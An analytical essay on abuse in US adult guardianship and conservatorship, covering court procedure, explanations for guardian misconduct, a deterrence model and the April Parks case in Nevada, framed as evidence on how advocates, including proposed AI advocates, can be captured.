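# Guardianship and conservatorship abuse as evidence on how advocates are captured, and what it means for AI advocates

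## How guardians and other court-appointed advocates work

In a guardianship, a court gives a person or an organisation the power to make decisions for someone it has found unable to make them. In adults, the usual causes of this inability are dementia, intellectual disability, mental illness, head injury and substance use, according to the Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview*. American courts are responsible for about 1.3 million such cases, according to the best available estimate, which Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) call uncertain in *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*. The person under guardianship, whom many statutes still call the ward, often did not choose the guardian and cannot instruct or dismiss them. Children in state care are in much the same position with the people who speak for them in court. Below, "advocate" means anyone appointed to act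 or speak for a person in this position.

*The Case for a Guardianship Court Improvement Program*, by Pogach and Wu, traces guardianship to an early fourteenth-century English statute that made the king guardian of subjects who could not manage their own property. Colonists brought the idea to America, where each state made its own law, so terms and procedures still vary. The early state laws protected property and paid little attention to the ward's rights. Courts dispensed with much of the usual procedure because they assumed that everyone involved wanted what was good for the ward, an assumption that cases of abuse put in doubt.

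### Who the guardians are

In many states a guardian makes personal decisions for the ward, such as where to live and what medical treatment to have, and a conservator manages the ward's money. California calls the guardian of any adult a conservator. "Guardian" here means either role unless the difference matters. A full (or "plenary") guardianship transfers nearly all decisions to the guardian, while a limited one transfers only those named in the court order.

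Most guardians are relatives or others close to the ward. A professional guardian serves unrelated wards for pay, usually from the wards' own money. Washington State applies the term to a non-relative who charges fees for three or more people. Public guardians serve people who have nobody else. Virginia's programme, for example, takes adults who have no willing decision-maker and cannot pay for one, and contracts with 11 providers to look after up to 1,349 of them, according to the Virginia Department for Aging and Rehabilitative Services' *Biennial Report* (2026). AARP's *Adult Guardianship* notes that such programmes are often short of staff and money.

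An agent under a power of attorney may do the same work as a guardian, but the person chooses the agent and signs the document while still able to understand it. As Sherman (2019) explains in *Helping Those Who Can No Longer Help Themselves*, the document is revocable and takes away no rights. No court appoints the agent, and usually no court reviews what the agent does afterwards. Teaster and colleagues reviewed media accounts and found that financial exploitation was more likely to occur through misused powers of attorney and to involve relatives or caregivers who were not guardians. Press stories are a poor sample, and the finding gives no rate of abuse per agent or per guardian. Still, it counts against the idea that court appointment is what makes protectors abusive.

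### One case from petition to restoration

The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Anatomy of a Guardianship* presents a teaching case. Gloria, an 86-year-old widow with heart failure and dementia, lives with her son Felipe, who is unemployed and drinks heavily. Her daughter Sonia visits from another state and finds Gloria malnourished and confused, with the bills unpaid and her bank card missing. Sonia angrily files for guardianship.

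Suppose Gloria lives in Washington. The Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023) is the state's version of a 2017 model law. Only a handful of states have enacted the model in full, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Establishing Guardianships*, so the law as written probably gives Gloria more protection than she would have in most other states.

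**The petition.** The Washington State Legislature's *Petition for appointment of guardian for adult* allows anyone "interested in an adult's welfare" to file. Petitioners are often institutions. Sherman cites a 2016 New York study in which family and friends brought 43% of petitions, social services or adult protective services (the agencies that look into mistreatment of vulnerable adults) 22%, nursing homes 15% and hospitals 10%. CBS News reported an analysis of Manhattan petitions in which protective services brought 40%, family and friends about 25%, and hospitals and nursing homes together almost 29%. The figures for families differ, but in both analyses at least a quarter of petitions came from institutions that provide care and charge for it.

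Some of those institutions petition for guardianship to get their bills paid. ABA Journal's *Nursing homes seek guardianships of patients to ensure the bills get paid* summarises a New York Times investigation that found nursing homes doing this even when a relative was already in charge of paying. Hospitals sometimes petition so that a guardian can approve a patient's discharge to a nursing home. The National Center on Elder Abuse calls this the "hospital to guardianship pipeline" and warns that the petition may be unnecessary if it serves the hospital's convenience.

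The Washington State Legislature's *Notice of hearing for appointment of guardian for adult* requires that Gloria receive the papers in person within five court days of filing, and that the court hear the case within sixty days unless it grants an extension. She is less certain to get a lawyer. The 2023 text required the court to appoint one at public expense if she could not afford one or could not access her money. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview*, Washington has since narrowed the right to people who object to the petition. People too confused to understand the papers are unlikely to object, so they may not get a lawyer.

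A right to a lawyer can also go unused. In Maine, a respondent (the person the petition concerns) gets a lawyer only if they ask for one or a judge sees the need. The advocacy group Disability Rights Maine collected data on 2,334 cases filed there from 2019 to 2021 and found that 75% of the adults had no lawyer, according to Disability Scoop's *Adults In Guardianships Often Never Receive Legal Counsel* (2024). The Maine Monitor puts the figure at 90% for adults with developmental disabilities.

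**The visitor and the capacity evaluation.** The court sends a visitor to see Gloria, explain the petition in terms she can follow, and ask what she thinks of Sonia as guardian. The visitor inspects her home, talks to people who have treated her, and reports to the court at least fifteen days before the hearing. The visitor also selects a clinician to examine her. The clinician must have nothing to gain or lose from the result, and if Gloria objects to the one selected, she can name another.

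The clinician describes what Gloria can and cannot do, how her medicines affect her thinking, and whether she is likely to improve. A diagnosis of dementia is not enough, because she may be unable to manage investments but still able to decide who visits her. Sherman notes that a person with Alzheimer's disease can have full capacity one day and much less the next. A short report that consists mostly of conclusions is therefore a warning sign, and the National Center on Elder Abuse lists it as one.

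**Emergency orders.** Sonia could have asked for an emergency guardian at the outset. The court would need clear and convincing evidence that the appointment was likely to prevent substantial and irreparable harm, and it could grant only the powers the emergency required. The order lasts up to sixty days, and the court can extend it once for another sixty. Gloria normally gets fourteen days' notice of the hearing. If harm would come sooner than that, the court can appoint a guardian first, tell her within 48 hours and hold a hearing within five days. This helps when someone is emptying a bank account, but it also means that a guardian can be in charge before anyone has argued against the appointment.

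**The hearing.** Gloria may call witnesses, question the visitor and the clinician, and demand a jury. The hearing cannot normally go ahead without her. To appoint Sonia, the judge must find clear and convincing evidence that nothing less restrictive would meet Gloria's needs. One less restrictive option is supported decision-making, in which Gloria would choose people to help her make decisions but keep the legal right to make them herself. In practice, an uncontested hearing may be brief, with few witnesses or none.

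The statute favours limited orders. Pogach and Wu report that most guardians seem to receive full powers anyway, though they call the evidence anecdotal. Kristin Booth Glen, a former New York judge whom Sherman quotes, blamed overburdened courts, petitioners who routinely ask for full powers, little independent evaluation and the lack of lawyers.

As Gloria's guardian, Sonia can now choose where Gloria lives and consent to her medical care, unless the court order limits these powers. If the court also makes Sonia conservator, she controls Gloria's money. Gloria keeps the right to vote and to marry unless the judge makes specific findings against her. Sonia cannot cut Gloria off from friends at will. She can move Gloria to a place that restricts Gloria's freedom to leave only if the court approves, the move is in Sonia's filed plan, or Sonia gives fourteen days' notice and no one objects.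 Congressman Claude Pepper told a 1987 hearing that "the typical ward has fewer rights than the typical convicted felon," and these limits address that complaint.

**Reports and accounts.** Within ninety days Sonia must file a plan for Gloria's care, including what she proposes to charge. She must then report on Gloria's health and living arrangements, her own visits to Gloria, and whether the guardianship should continue. The court decides whether these reports are due every one, two or three years. Many states require a report every year. A guardian of property also files an inventory at the start and then periodic accounts showing the opening balance, income, spending and closing balance. The court may require a bond, a kind of insurance that repays the ward if money disappears.

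All of this depends on someone reading the filings, which the guardian writes. Once a Washington court approves a report, the law presumes that whatever the report adequately disclosed is accurate until someone proves otherwise. The law also makes any required monitoring programme "subject to appropriation", so the programme exists only if the legislature funds it.

A guardian may charge a reasonable fee, which the court must approve after weighing factors such as the difficulty of the work, its effect on the ward and local rates. The money generally comes from the ward's estate, which in many cases also pays the visitor and the ward's own lawyer. If Gloria later asks the court to end the guardianship, the court can order payment to her guardian for time spent opposing her, to the extent it finds the opposition reasonably necessary to protect her interests.

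Because Gloria has dementia, she may have a guardian for the rest of her life. But the court can replace a guardian who fails in the job, or end the guardianship and return her rights, which lawyers call restoration. Gloria can petition for restoration, and a letter from her can be enough to require a hearing. Once she produces basic evidence for ending the guardianship, the court must end it unless someone proves that she still needs it. A guardian must also tell the court at once if the ward recovers the ability to exercise a lost right. That recovery would be good news for Sonia, but a professional guardian who reports it may lose a client.

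### What the ward would choose, and what is good for the ward

A guardian has two standards for making decisions. Under substituted judgment, the guardian chooses what the ward would have chosen, and under best interests, the guardian chooses what would be good for the ward. Suppose Gloria always said that she would rather risk a fall in her own kitchen than be safe in a nursing home, and she now falls about once a month. A guardian following substituted judgment would keep her at home with whatever help she can afford, while one following best interests may well move her to a nursing home.

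Washington law puts substituted judgment, or deciding as the ward would, first. The guardian falls back on the ward's best interests if the guardian cannot work out what the ward would want, or reasonably believes that the ward's choice would "unreasonably harm" her. The harm exception gives the guardian considerable discretion, because the guardian is the first to decide which harms are unreasonable. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) describes the model law as a similar move from best interests toward substituted judgment.

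### Advocates for children

When a court removes a child from home for abuse or neglect, it usually gives custody to the state's child welfare agency, whose caseworkers then decide where the child lives. Other people speak for the child in court. A guardian ad litem, often a lawyer, represents the child's best interests in that one case. A CASA volunteer (court-appointed special advocate) is a trained layperson who gets to know the child and reports to the judge. Some states also give the child a lawyer who argues for what the child wants, as a lawyer would for any client. Others ask one person to represent both the child's best interests and the child's wishes, which can conflict badly, as when a fourteen-year-old wants to go home to a dangerous parent.

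### Capture

An advocate is captured when it reliably serves its own interest, or a third party's, instead of the interest of the person it represents. A court or agency that oversees advocates can be captured in the same way. Capture doesn't require a crime. For example, a professional guardian might place her wards in one care home because its manager refers new clients to her, bill for visits that do the wards little good, and itemise every hour in reports that the court approves. She is captured even though she has stolen nothing. A guardian who takes a ward's money once but otherwise looks after the ward loyally has committed theft, but isn't captured in this sense.

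Neglect differs from capture because it may not benefit anyone. An overworked public guardian who never visits gains nothing by staying away, but if a guardian took on too many wards to collect the fees, the same empty visiting log is evidence of capture. Honest errors should go in both directions, with too much spent on one ward and too little on another, whereas a captured guardian's errors repeatedly benefit the guardian. These categories can be hard to separate. Guardians who expect to be blamed for a fall but not for loneliness will tend to keep wards behind locked doors, and may sincerely think this is kind. One decision rarely shows whether the cause is neglect, honest error or capture, and a judge who reads one file at a time is badly placed to see a pattern.

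Teaster and colleagues distinguish abuse by a guardian (harmful acts by the person or body appointed) from systemic guardianship abuse, which lies in how courts appoint guardians, the results of those appointments, and how courts monitor guardians. If a judge gave Sonia full powers over her mother, Gloria, who needed help only with her bills, Gloria would lose rights she was able to use even if Sonia behaved perfectly. Capture can occur at either level. Teaster and colleagues observe that judges in some jurisdictions have incentives to close cases quickly, although a guardianship case only begins with the appointment.

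The question now also applies to AI, because some writers propose AI systems that would advocate for people's interests. Some of those people, such as small children and adults with advanced dementia, could not tell the system that it had misunderstood them, or replace it.

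## Four explanations of why protectors fail the people they protect

Guardians' associations and prosecutors mostly attribute guardianship abuse to a small number of dishonest guardians. Auditors and court administrators say courts lack the staff and data to notice it. Reporters and some law scholars blame how guardians get clients and how they are paid, and disability advocates blame the law for taking away the ward's power to object. These explanations are compatible, and many people hold more than one. But they lead to different remedies, such as licensing exams and court auditors, which compete for the same state money.

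All four explanations describe what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as the owner of a house, relies on an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the work and would prefer to do less of it and be paid more. Owners protect themselves by choosing the builder, inspecting the work, withholding payment and, if necessary, hiring someone else. A ward usually can't do these things, so a judge does them instead. But the judge is also an agent, and may care more about clearing a crowded docket than about any one ward.

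Nobody can settle the disagreement by counting cases. *Elder Abuse* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found too little data to give a national figure on abuse by guardians. None of the state court experts Teaster and colleagues consulted could give the number of confirmed cases in their own state. The evidence has to come from the cases that did surface: who the abusers were, how long the abuse went on, what the courts knew, and who spoke up.

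### A few guardians are criminals

In *'I Care a Lot'*, the Arizona law firm Fleming & Curti defends guardians in reply to a film about a woman who uses guardianship to rob old people. The firm is itself a licensed fiduciary, a professional licensed to manage other people's affairs. It objects that, out of 1.3 million guardianships, the film's promoters kept returning to "one bad apple case", that of April Parks in Nevada. It adds that a swindler in Arizona would have to get past a doctor's sworn report, a lawyer for the ward, an independent investigator and notice to the family. Licensed fiduciaries there must also keep up their training, answer complaints and submit to audits.

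Even NASGA, a victims' group, accepts part of this: "Certainly most guardianship works." Erica Wood, who co-wrote the study by Teaster and colleagues, described most guardians as "dedicated and caring" in the Office of Justice Programs' podcast *Guardianship Abuse* (2025), but said that an unknown number exploit their wards.

The complaint about press coverage is also fair. BuzzFeed News examined 200 guardianships and found that 130 (65%) exposed the ward to financial exploitation, according to *Beyond Britney*, a summary by the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ). If the reporters chose cases that already looked suspicious, as investigative reporters normally do, the share among all guardianships may be much lower.

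One explanation is that some guardians are dishonest, so states should keep such people out and punish those who get in. In Ferguson's interview *Why Are Standards of Practice for Guardianship Important?*, Paul Seideman, then president of the National Guardianship Association, said there will always be some "bad actors" who misuse their authority. His association wants states to certify professional guardians. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also spoke of "bad actors" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Announces the Arrest of Los Angeles Area Licensed Fiduciary* (2026). Prosecutors charged the fiduciary and his accountant with stealing over $6 million from five clients between 2018 and 2025. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, his licence did not prevent seven years of theft.

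If the abuse comes from a few dishonest people, many of them should show warning signs before a court appoints them. Licensed guardians should also commit less abuse than unlicensed ones, and removing an abusive guardian should end the abuse in that court's cases.

The first of these predictions has some support. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people. In 6 of them, the court had appointed someone with a criminal conviction or serious money problems. GAO reported no such failure in the other 14, so better screening might have missed most of these guardians. Investigators also applied for certification in four states under two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the requirements in all four. However, they had deliberately picked states without fingerprint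 checks or long training courses, so the test showed that certification in those states was weak, but not whether stricter certification would work.

Screening also depends on earlier prosecutions. GAO has cautioned that background checks may miss abusers because many elder abuse cases are never prosecuted, according to Financial Advisor's *Senators, GAO Decry Elder Financial Abuse by Guardians*. A guardian who quietly repays stolen money and moves to another county may have a clean record.

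Even if most guardians are honest, a few dishonest ones could harm a large share of wards, because some guardians have many wards. OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, found that most guardians in the cases it analysed had ten or fewer wards, but that 40% of wards had a guardian with more than 30. The report found one guardian with 275 wards.

### Courts cannot see what guardians do

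In 12 of its 20 cases, GAO found that the court had failed to oversee the guardian after the appointment. GAO chose cases that had already ended in a finding of guilt or liability, so 12 in 20 isn't an estimate for guardianships in general. Managers of a private agency in Alaska stole at least $454,000 over four years from at least 78 people. The executive director used wards' money for his mortgage, his credit card bills and his children's camp. An auditor with the bank statements would probably have noticed thefts this crude, which suggests that nobody was looking closely.

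Other agencies may not make up for gaps in court supervision. Wood told the Office of Justice Programs that adult protective services often don't report a suspect guardian to the court because they assume the court is already supervising the guardian. In 11 of GAO's 20 cases, courts and federal agencies communicated poorly or not at all about an abusive guardian, which let the guardian keep harming the same ward or others.

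People who hold this view tend to ask for basic measures. The National Center for State Courts' *Adult Guardianship Court Data and Issues* lists recommendations that the center, a research body serving state courts, worked on with a task force of state chief justices and court administrators. The first is that each state should count the guardianship cases that begin, continue and end each year. GAO also described local efforts to search accounts for "red flags" such as unusually high fees or heavy spending on restaurants and cars.

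Guardians themselves often agree. Terry Hammond, then executive director of the National Guardianship Association, conceded in *Testimony Before the Senate Special Committee on Aging* that courts do not monitor cases properly, and asked for federal money to fix this. Guardians founded the association in 1988 after an Associated Press investigation exposed failures in state guardianship systems.

Monitoring has a large advantage over screening because nobody has to predict who will steal. It can catch a guardian who was honest for ten years and began stealing after running into debt. It can also catch innocent mistakes, such as a daughter paying her own bills and her mother's from one account.

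If abuse continues mainly because courts don't see it, courts that start auditing accounts and visiting wards should first uncover abuse they had missed and then see abuse decline. In the bad cases, we should also find that the incriminating evidence was missing from the court's files or that the court never read it. Where a judge read it and took no action, more monitoring would not have helped.

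### The incentives are wrong

The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica found such a case in New York. Yvonne Murphy was a professional guardian who also owned a home care company. State law bars guardians from selling health care to their wards unless the court finds that no one else is available. ProPublica found that Murphy, as guardian or court-appointed care manager, referred wards to her own company at least 20 times. Over three years, the company took in $1.5 million from wards, about a quarter of its income.

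In 2015 a court examiner, whose job was to review Murphy's work, warned in writing of a conflict of interest, and a clerk underlined the words and drew a star beside them. The judge ordered a review of whether the ward's care was suitable, and the reviewer approved the care, but the file contains no ruling on the conflict. The payments continued, and the judge gave Murphy 11 more guardianships. In court records, Murphy denied wrongdoing. Another judge eventually barred her from serving as a guardian.

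A judge might let this pass because of workload. New York City has just over a dozen judges for 17,411 people under guardianship, or roughly 1,300 each. "The easiest way to reduce the workload is not to look for problems," the law professor Nina Kohn told ProPublica. Judges also need guardians who will take difficult cases, and there are few of them. Murphy's lawyer argued in her defence that sanctions would discourage others from serving.

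The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulated industries often end up steering their regulators, partly because an industry cares more about the rules than anyone else does. Something similar may happen in a guardianship court, where the judge sees the same guardians every month and may see a ward once. But judges can still choose to scrutinize a guardian's payments. A judge on Long Island approved one payment to Murphy's company and ordered her to disclose in future requests any compensation she received from the company's services. After that, the payments in that case stopped.

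Referrals create another conflict. Disability Rights Texas' *In the Name of Protection* summarises a Bloomberg Law investigation that found an Indiana guardian had taken on at least 420 clients since 2016, most of them referred by nursing homes. A guardian in that position has a reason not to dispute a home's bills or move a client somewhere better. The same summary describes lawyers who serve as guardian and counsel for the artist Peter Max, each billing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and seeking more in fees the longer they fight his family.

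The campaigner Kornicki (2026), in *Who pays for Guardianship?*, calls guardianship "a billing machine". Her language is heated, but she is right that guardianship differs from an ordinary market, where paying gives the customer some control. The ward pays, but the judge and the referring institution have the control.

High fees don't prove capture, because a lawyer who spends two years fighting a greedy relative may be helping the ward. Professional fees also can't explain every failure. Some officials whom Teaster and colleagues interviewed said that most of the potential fraud cases investigated involved family guardians, who don't depend on referrals for income. But Seideman, whom Ferguson interviewed, estimated that about 80% of guardians are relatives or close associates, so relatives would make up most of the suspects even if they offended no more often than professionals. Relatives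 can also have a conflict of interest, such as when paying for good care reduces their inheritance.

If incentives are the main cause, we would expect wards with savings to get too many paid services and poor wards to get too little attention. We would also expect much of the harm to be lawful and approved by a judge, and guardians to behave differently when the fee rules change, even if the same people stay in the job. The remedy would be to change who selects guardians and what earns them money, for example by enforcing bans on self-dealing and stopping care homes from choosing the person who will check their bills.

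### Guardianship silences the ward

The ward knows every day whether there is enough food and whether friends can visit, while a court may read one report a year. Disability advocates argue that guardianship stops the ward from reporting what they know. The guardian may control the ward's telephone, visitors and access to money for a lawyer, and officials can dismiss a complaint as a symptom of the condition that led to the guardianship. The Center for Public Representation, a disability law organisation, told Congress that guardianship is "overused and often abused" and puts people at risk of the exploitation it should prevent.

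The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities went further in its General Comment No. 1 (2014), which interpreted the UN disability convention as requiring states to abolish systems in which one person decides for another and provide supported decision-making instead. On this reading, guardianship violates the ward's equality before the law even when the guardian is honest and kind. The United States has not ratified the convention (Kohn 2021, *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*).

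Support can mean finding information, explaining options, interpreting a person's words or behaviour, or telling a bank what the person has decided. The *Statement from Disability Justice and Supported Decision-Making Advocates* lists the National Council on Disability (a federal agency), the American Bar Association and the National Guardianship Association among its supporters. Their agreement may be limited, since an association of guardians can welcome support as an alternative for some people without wanting to abolish guardianship.

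Advocates also point out that people rarely leave guardianship. Virginia courts granted more than 4,000 guardianships between 2015 and 2021, and only ten people had their rights restored, according to Howze (2026), in *Judicial Leadership*. These figures are hard to interpret because they don't separate wards who could probably have managed with help, but had no way to ask for it, from those with conditions such as dementia that don't improve.

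That second group is the main problem for this explanation. A woman with advanced dementia may not know that her savings are gone, and giving back her legal rights won't help her find out. People can also exploit someone who has never had a guardian. Kohn supports the idea of supported decision-making but argues that most American statutes on it give new powers to supporters, often relatives, and leave disabled people at greater risk of exploitation. She would prefer to bar courts from removing the decision-making rights of anyone who can decide with help.

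If silence is the main cause, the records of bad cases should contain early complaints from wards whom nobody believed. Abuse should last longer where the guardian has isolated the ward. Wards who keep their rights, or who have a lawyer who takes instructions from them, should expose abuse even in courts with poor monitoring.

### A simple model of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in 1968 as a choice that is worth making when the gain exceeds the expected punishment. The same reasoning can show how the four explanations fit together. The illustration below uses invented numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones.

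Let *w*, *f* and *c* be the chances that the ward, the family and the court, respectively, expose an abusive guardian in a given year. If these chances are independent, the guardian escapes only when all three miss the abuse, so the yearly chance of exposure is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)(1 − *c*).

Abuse pays when the guardian's gain is greater than the penalty times *p*, the chance that someone exposes the abuse. Suppose the ward and the family each have a 30% chance of exposing the guardian, the court has a 5% chance, and the penalty is worth $200,000. Then *p* is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95), or about 0.53, and abuse pays only if the guardian can take more than about $107,000 in the year.

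| Who can expose the guardian | Yearly chance of exposure | Gain above which abuse pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ward, family and court | 0.53 | $107,000 |
| Family and court | 0.34 | $67,000 |
| Court alone | 0.05 | $10,000 |
| Court alone, with *c* raised to 0.3 | 0.30 | $60,000 |
| Ward, family and court, with *c* raised to 0.3 | 0.66 | $131,000 |

Once the ward and family are silent, stealing $10,001 is worth the risk. The effect of their silence grows over time. A guardian who steals every year has about an 81% chance of going four years without being caught when only the court is watching, and about a 5% chance when the ward and family can speak too.

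Prosecutors want to raise the penalty, and licensing boards want to exclude people who would consider stealing at all. GAO and the National Center for State Courts want to raise *c*. People who blame incentives want to reduce the gain. Disability advocates want to raise *w*, and often *f*, because a guardian who isolates a ward keeps the family from seeing what is happening.

With these numbers, better monitoring raises the threshold about twice as much for a ward who has nobody else. Raising *c* from 0.05 to 0.3 adds $50,000 when only the court is watching and about $24,000 when the ward and family can also speak. Larger penalties are a poor substitute because, with only the court watching, the penalty would have to rise from $200,000 to about $2.1 million to restore the original threshold. In the Alaska case, the victims got back only part of their money, and prosecutors filed no charges.

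The model explains theft better than other failures. Neglect often brings the guardian no gain to weigh against a penalty. Someone who sincerely believes her own company provides the best care isn't calculating the odds of exposure. If the profit comes from lawful fees, the penalty is zero and exposure doesn't deter anyone. The three chances also aren't really independent. Courts often learn of abuse from complaints, so silencing the ward and family would probably push *c* below 0.05.

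The model also assumes that exposure leads to punishment, but in Murphy's case it did not for years. Multiplying *p* by the chance that a judge acts on what is exposed corrects for this. If judges act one time in ten, the threshold falls from $107,000 to about $10,700, almost as low as it would be if the ward and family could not speak.

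## April Parks in Nevada, and whether licensing stops dishonest guardians

April Parks, the guardian in the "one bad apple case", ran a company called A Private Professional Guardian in Boulder City, near Las Vegas. She often made decisions for 50 to 100 people at a time, and in 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison. Parks was clearly dishonest, but it is harder to tell whether a check before she started would have kept her from becoming a guardian, and whether her wards would have been safe with a different guardian in the same court.

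### How Parks found and billed her wards

One morning in 2013, Parks knocked at the home of Rudy and Rennie North, who were in their mid-seventies. She told them that she was their guardian, controlled their money, and was moving them to an assisted living home in Boulder City. If they refused, she would call the police. They argued, then went with her. Their daughter, who lived a few minutes away, came to visit and found them gone. Rachel Aviv told their story in The New Yorker in 2017 and then on the radio, in KNPR's *Guardianship System In Nevada Under Scrutiny* (2017).

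The Norths hadn't heard about the guardianship because Parks had petitioned *ex parte*, so the judge could decide without hearing from them or their family, and relied on the papers Parks supplied. Aviv said Parks found people through a "vast referral network" of lawyers, doctors and rehabilitation facilities. Herman Mesloh, who is blind, first met her in a rehabilitation centre after several operations. He said at the sentencing hearing that he was then cut off from his wife for six months, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars* (2019).

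Once the Norths were in Boulder City, Parks and her team inventoried their house and sold as many of the valuables as they could, according to KNPR's *Guardianship System Still Under Scrutiny*. The couple were under her control for 18 months to two years, depending on the account. By the time they got home, most of their money was gone.

Parks also billed wards for work that was unnecessary or never done. The Associated Press (2017) described some of the methods in the indictment. Wards paid for her husband to deliver court papers by hand when she could have filed them online, for someone to deposit money at the bank in person, and for home visits to drop off holiday gifts. Parks billed one man $4,800 although he died two days after she filed her petition.

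Lawyers for the county's public guardian, which took over 39 of Parks's cases, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that she had billed twice for the same service on the same day and charged $170 an hour to open wards' mail (*Questions surround professional guardian who left Nevada*, 2016). She left only a few hundred dollars in a ward's account, however large the estate. One 90-year-old woman was taping her shoes together because Parks, who had charged her more than $11,000 in fees, wouldn't buy her a new pair. Norman Weinstock, a ward for six years, read in the paperwork that Parks had bought him thousands of dollars' worth of clothes, but he remembered one pair of sneakers, two pairs of slippers and some clothes that didn't fit. The court has since restored his right to make his own decisions.

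In March 2017 a grand jury charged Parks with 212 felonies, and charges against her co-defendants brought the total to 270. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges* put the alleged theft at about $559,000 from 150 people, an average of roughly $3,700 each. Of that total, $1,300 was allegedly taken from the Norths, but Rudy North told the Associated Press (2018) that he had lost more than $1 million.

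North's figure is his own estimate, but some gap is likely because the $1,300 covers only overbilling. Much of the harm to the Norths probably came from the appointment itself. A guardian with full powers can move a couple into a home, pay for it from their savings and sell their furniture. If the court's order allows this, it may not count as theft, even when the couple never needed a guardian.

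Parks took a plea deal in November 2018. KTNV's *Four plead guilty in guardianship abuse case* (2018) lists five felony counts of exploitation, theft and perjury, and one more in a second case, involving a couple called the Flahertys. The Boulder City Review's *Ex-BC guardian indicted on additional felony charges* reports that prosecutors accused Parks and others of exploiting the Flahertys and their estate for $708,171, more than the combined alleged losses of all 150 people in the main indictment. The Las Vegas Sun reported that the judge ordered almost $560,000 in restitution and also sent Parks's husband and her office manager to prison. Parks told the court that she "never intended harm" and that "some things got ahead of us."

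### What the court approved and what it missed

Of the 212 charges against Parks, 74 were for offering false documents for filing and 58 were for perjury. More than 60% of the charges therefore concerned false statements, many of them in papers filed with public offices. This supports the view that courts fail to see what guardians do, although in this case the court had access to much of the evidence. For example, an auditor could have questioned the rate of $170 an hour for opening envelopes without first receiving a tip.

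Homa Woodrum, a Nevada official who had earlier represented the public guardian in the Parks cases, told KNPR that Parks "used the court to approve excessive fees for herself" and for her friends. In other cases Parks took fees without asking the court. A judge ordered her to return $22,000 to Weinstock because the court had never approved those fees.

The court had little capacity to check on guardians. A single judge decided the cases, and Clark County officials said they lacked the money, staff and authority to prevent exploitation, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Courts, lawmakers working on protection for weakest citizens*. In another case there, two successive guardians filed none of the required annual reports in five years, and the court didn't notice. Lochhead (2016) reported that when the court finally reviewed its files, fewer than half of the cases complied with state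 law. Most of the violations were innocent, because relatives hadn't known they had to file a report each year.

The Clark County court may not have known how many wards it had. The *Final Report* (2016) of a commission that the Nevada Supreme Court set up after the scandal gives 8,737 open adult cases in the county in May 2015 and 2,805 in September 2016. New cases kept arriving at about 65 a month, so roughly 7,000 must have come off the list in those 16 months. That many wards are unlikely to have died or recovered so quickly. The county court had probably been listing thousands of cases as open that it should have closed years earlier.

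Washoe County, which includes Reno, is a useful comparison because its guardians entered the job under the same state rules as those in Las Vegas. Judge David Hardy and his colleagues gave wards more say, narrowed guardians' authority, and reorganised the court to fund a compliance officer. Advocates for the elderly credited these changes with greatly reducing complaints, but they gave no figures, and Las Vegas may attract more professional guardians than Reno. If the advocates are right, a court can reduce abuse without changing who can be a guardian.

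Removing Parks protected her own wards, but she wasn't the only abuser in Clark County. Patience Bristol, another private guardian, went to prison for stealing at least $200,000 in money and property from four wards. Woodrum said she had been involved in 47 cases similar to the Norths'. Terry Williams, a citizen who had noticed a pattern of trouble in the court's files, said she last tried to report fraud to the Las Vegas police in 2006, five years before the first thefts in the main Parks indictment. She said they told her it was "not a police matter".

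### What Nevada changed

The commission held 15 meetings and heard more than nine hours of public comment. It mainly recommended that every person facing guardianship have a lawyer, whatever their means. At the time, people got a lawyer only if they asked for one and couldn't hire their own, and the law provided no money to pay for these lawyers, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Nevada Sup. Ct. Commission urges expansion of right to counsel* (2016). The commission proposed paying for the lawyers by adding $1.50 to the fee for recording documents. It also wanted guardians to get a court order before keeping family and friends away, and judges to explain in writing any decision not to require a bond or a blocked account.

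In 2017 the governor signed five reform bills. They created a bill of rights for people under guardianship and a State Guardianship Compliance Office, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada Supreme Court appoints 20 to guardian commission* (2017). Clark County went from one court handling these cases to three. People facing guardianship now get a lawyer at once and must normally attend the hearing. The petitioner must also notify the person's relatives of the case. If these rules had applied in 2013, the Norths would have had a lawyer, and their daughter would have known about the case.

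The compliance office hired an investigator and a forensic financial specialist in 2018, and judges have used them. In *Cresser v. Cresser*, a Nevada appeal published on FindLaw, the trial court had appointed one of the office's financial specialists after problems arose with a daughter's management of her father's estate.

Jim Berchtold, a legal aid lawyer who sat on the commission, told KNPR in 2019 that a private or public guardian was now unlikely to get away with what Parks did. Julie Belshe, the Norths' daughter, disagreed and said the state still did too little to stop guardians from isolating people. Berchtold had helped design the reforms, Belshe had seen the old system at its worst, and neither offered figures on abuse before and after. Berchtold conceded that guardians who are relatives get little training or oversight. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Laxalt Joins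 National Elder Fraud Sweep Announcement* (2018) mentions a son who, as guardian, took more than $88,000 from his father. Licensing wouldn't have affected him, because states that license or certify guardians generally exempt relatives.

### Whom a background check would catch

In 2015, a professional guardian in Nevada needed only a certificate from the Center for Guardianship Certification, a non-profit in Pennsylvania. The state did no background check of its own. GAO had already shown in 2010 that applicants could get the certificate with false credentials. Its undercover test covered Nevada, Illinois, New York and North Carolina, and used two invented applicants. One claimed to have a law degree, and the other claimed three years' experience at a guardianship firm that didn't exist. Both passed the center's exam, and the center listed them on its website as nationally certified guardians.

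New York required a seven-hour course with no test. Its law barred people with felony convictions from serving, but court officials told GAO that they relied on guardians to disclose them. In North Carolina, where certification was voluntary, both applicants passed the exam and received identification badges. None of the four states checked the credit of the applicant who had $30,000 in debt, a repossessed car and a credit score of 528.

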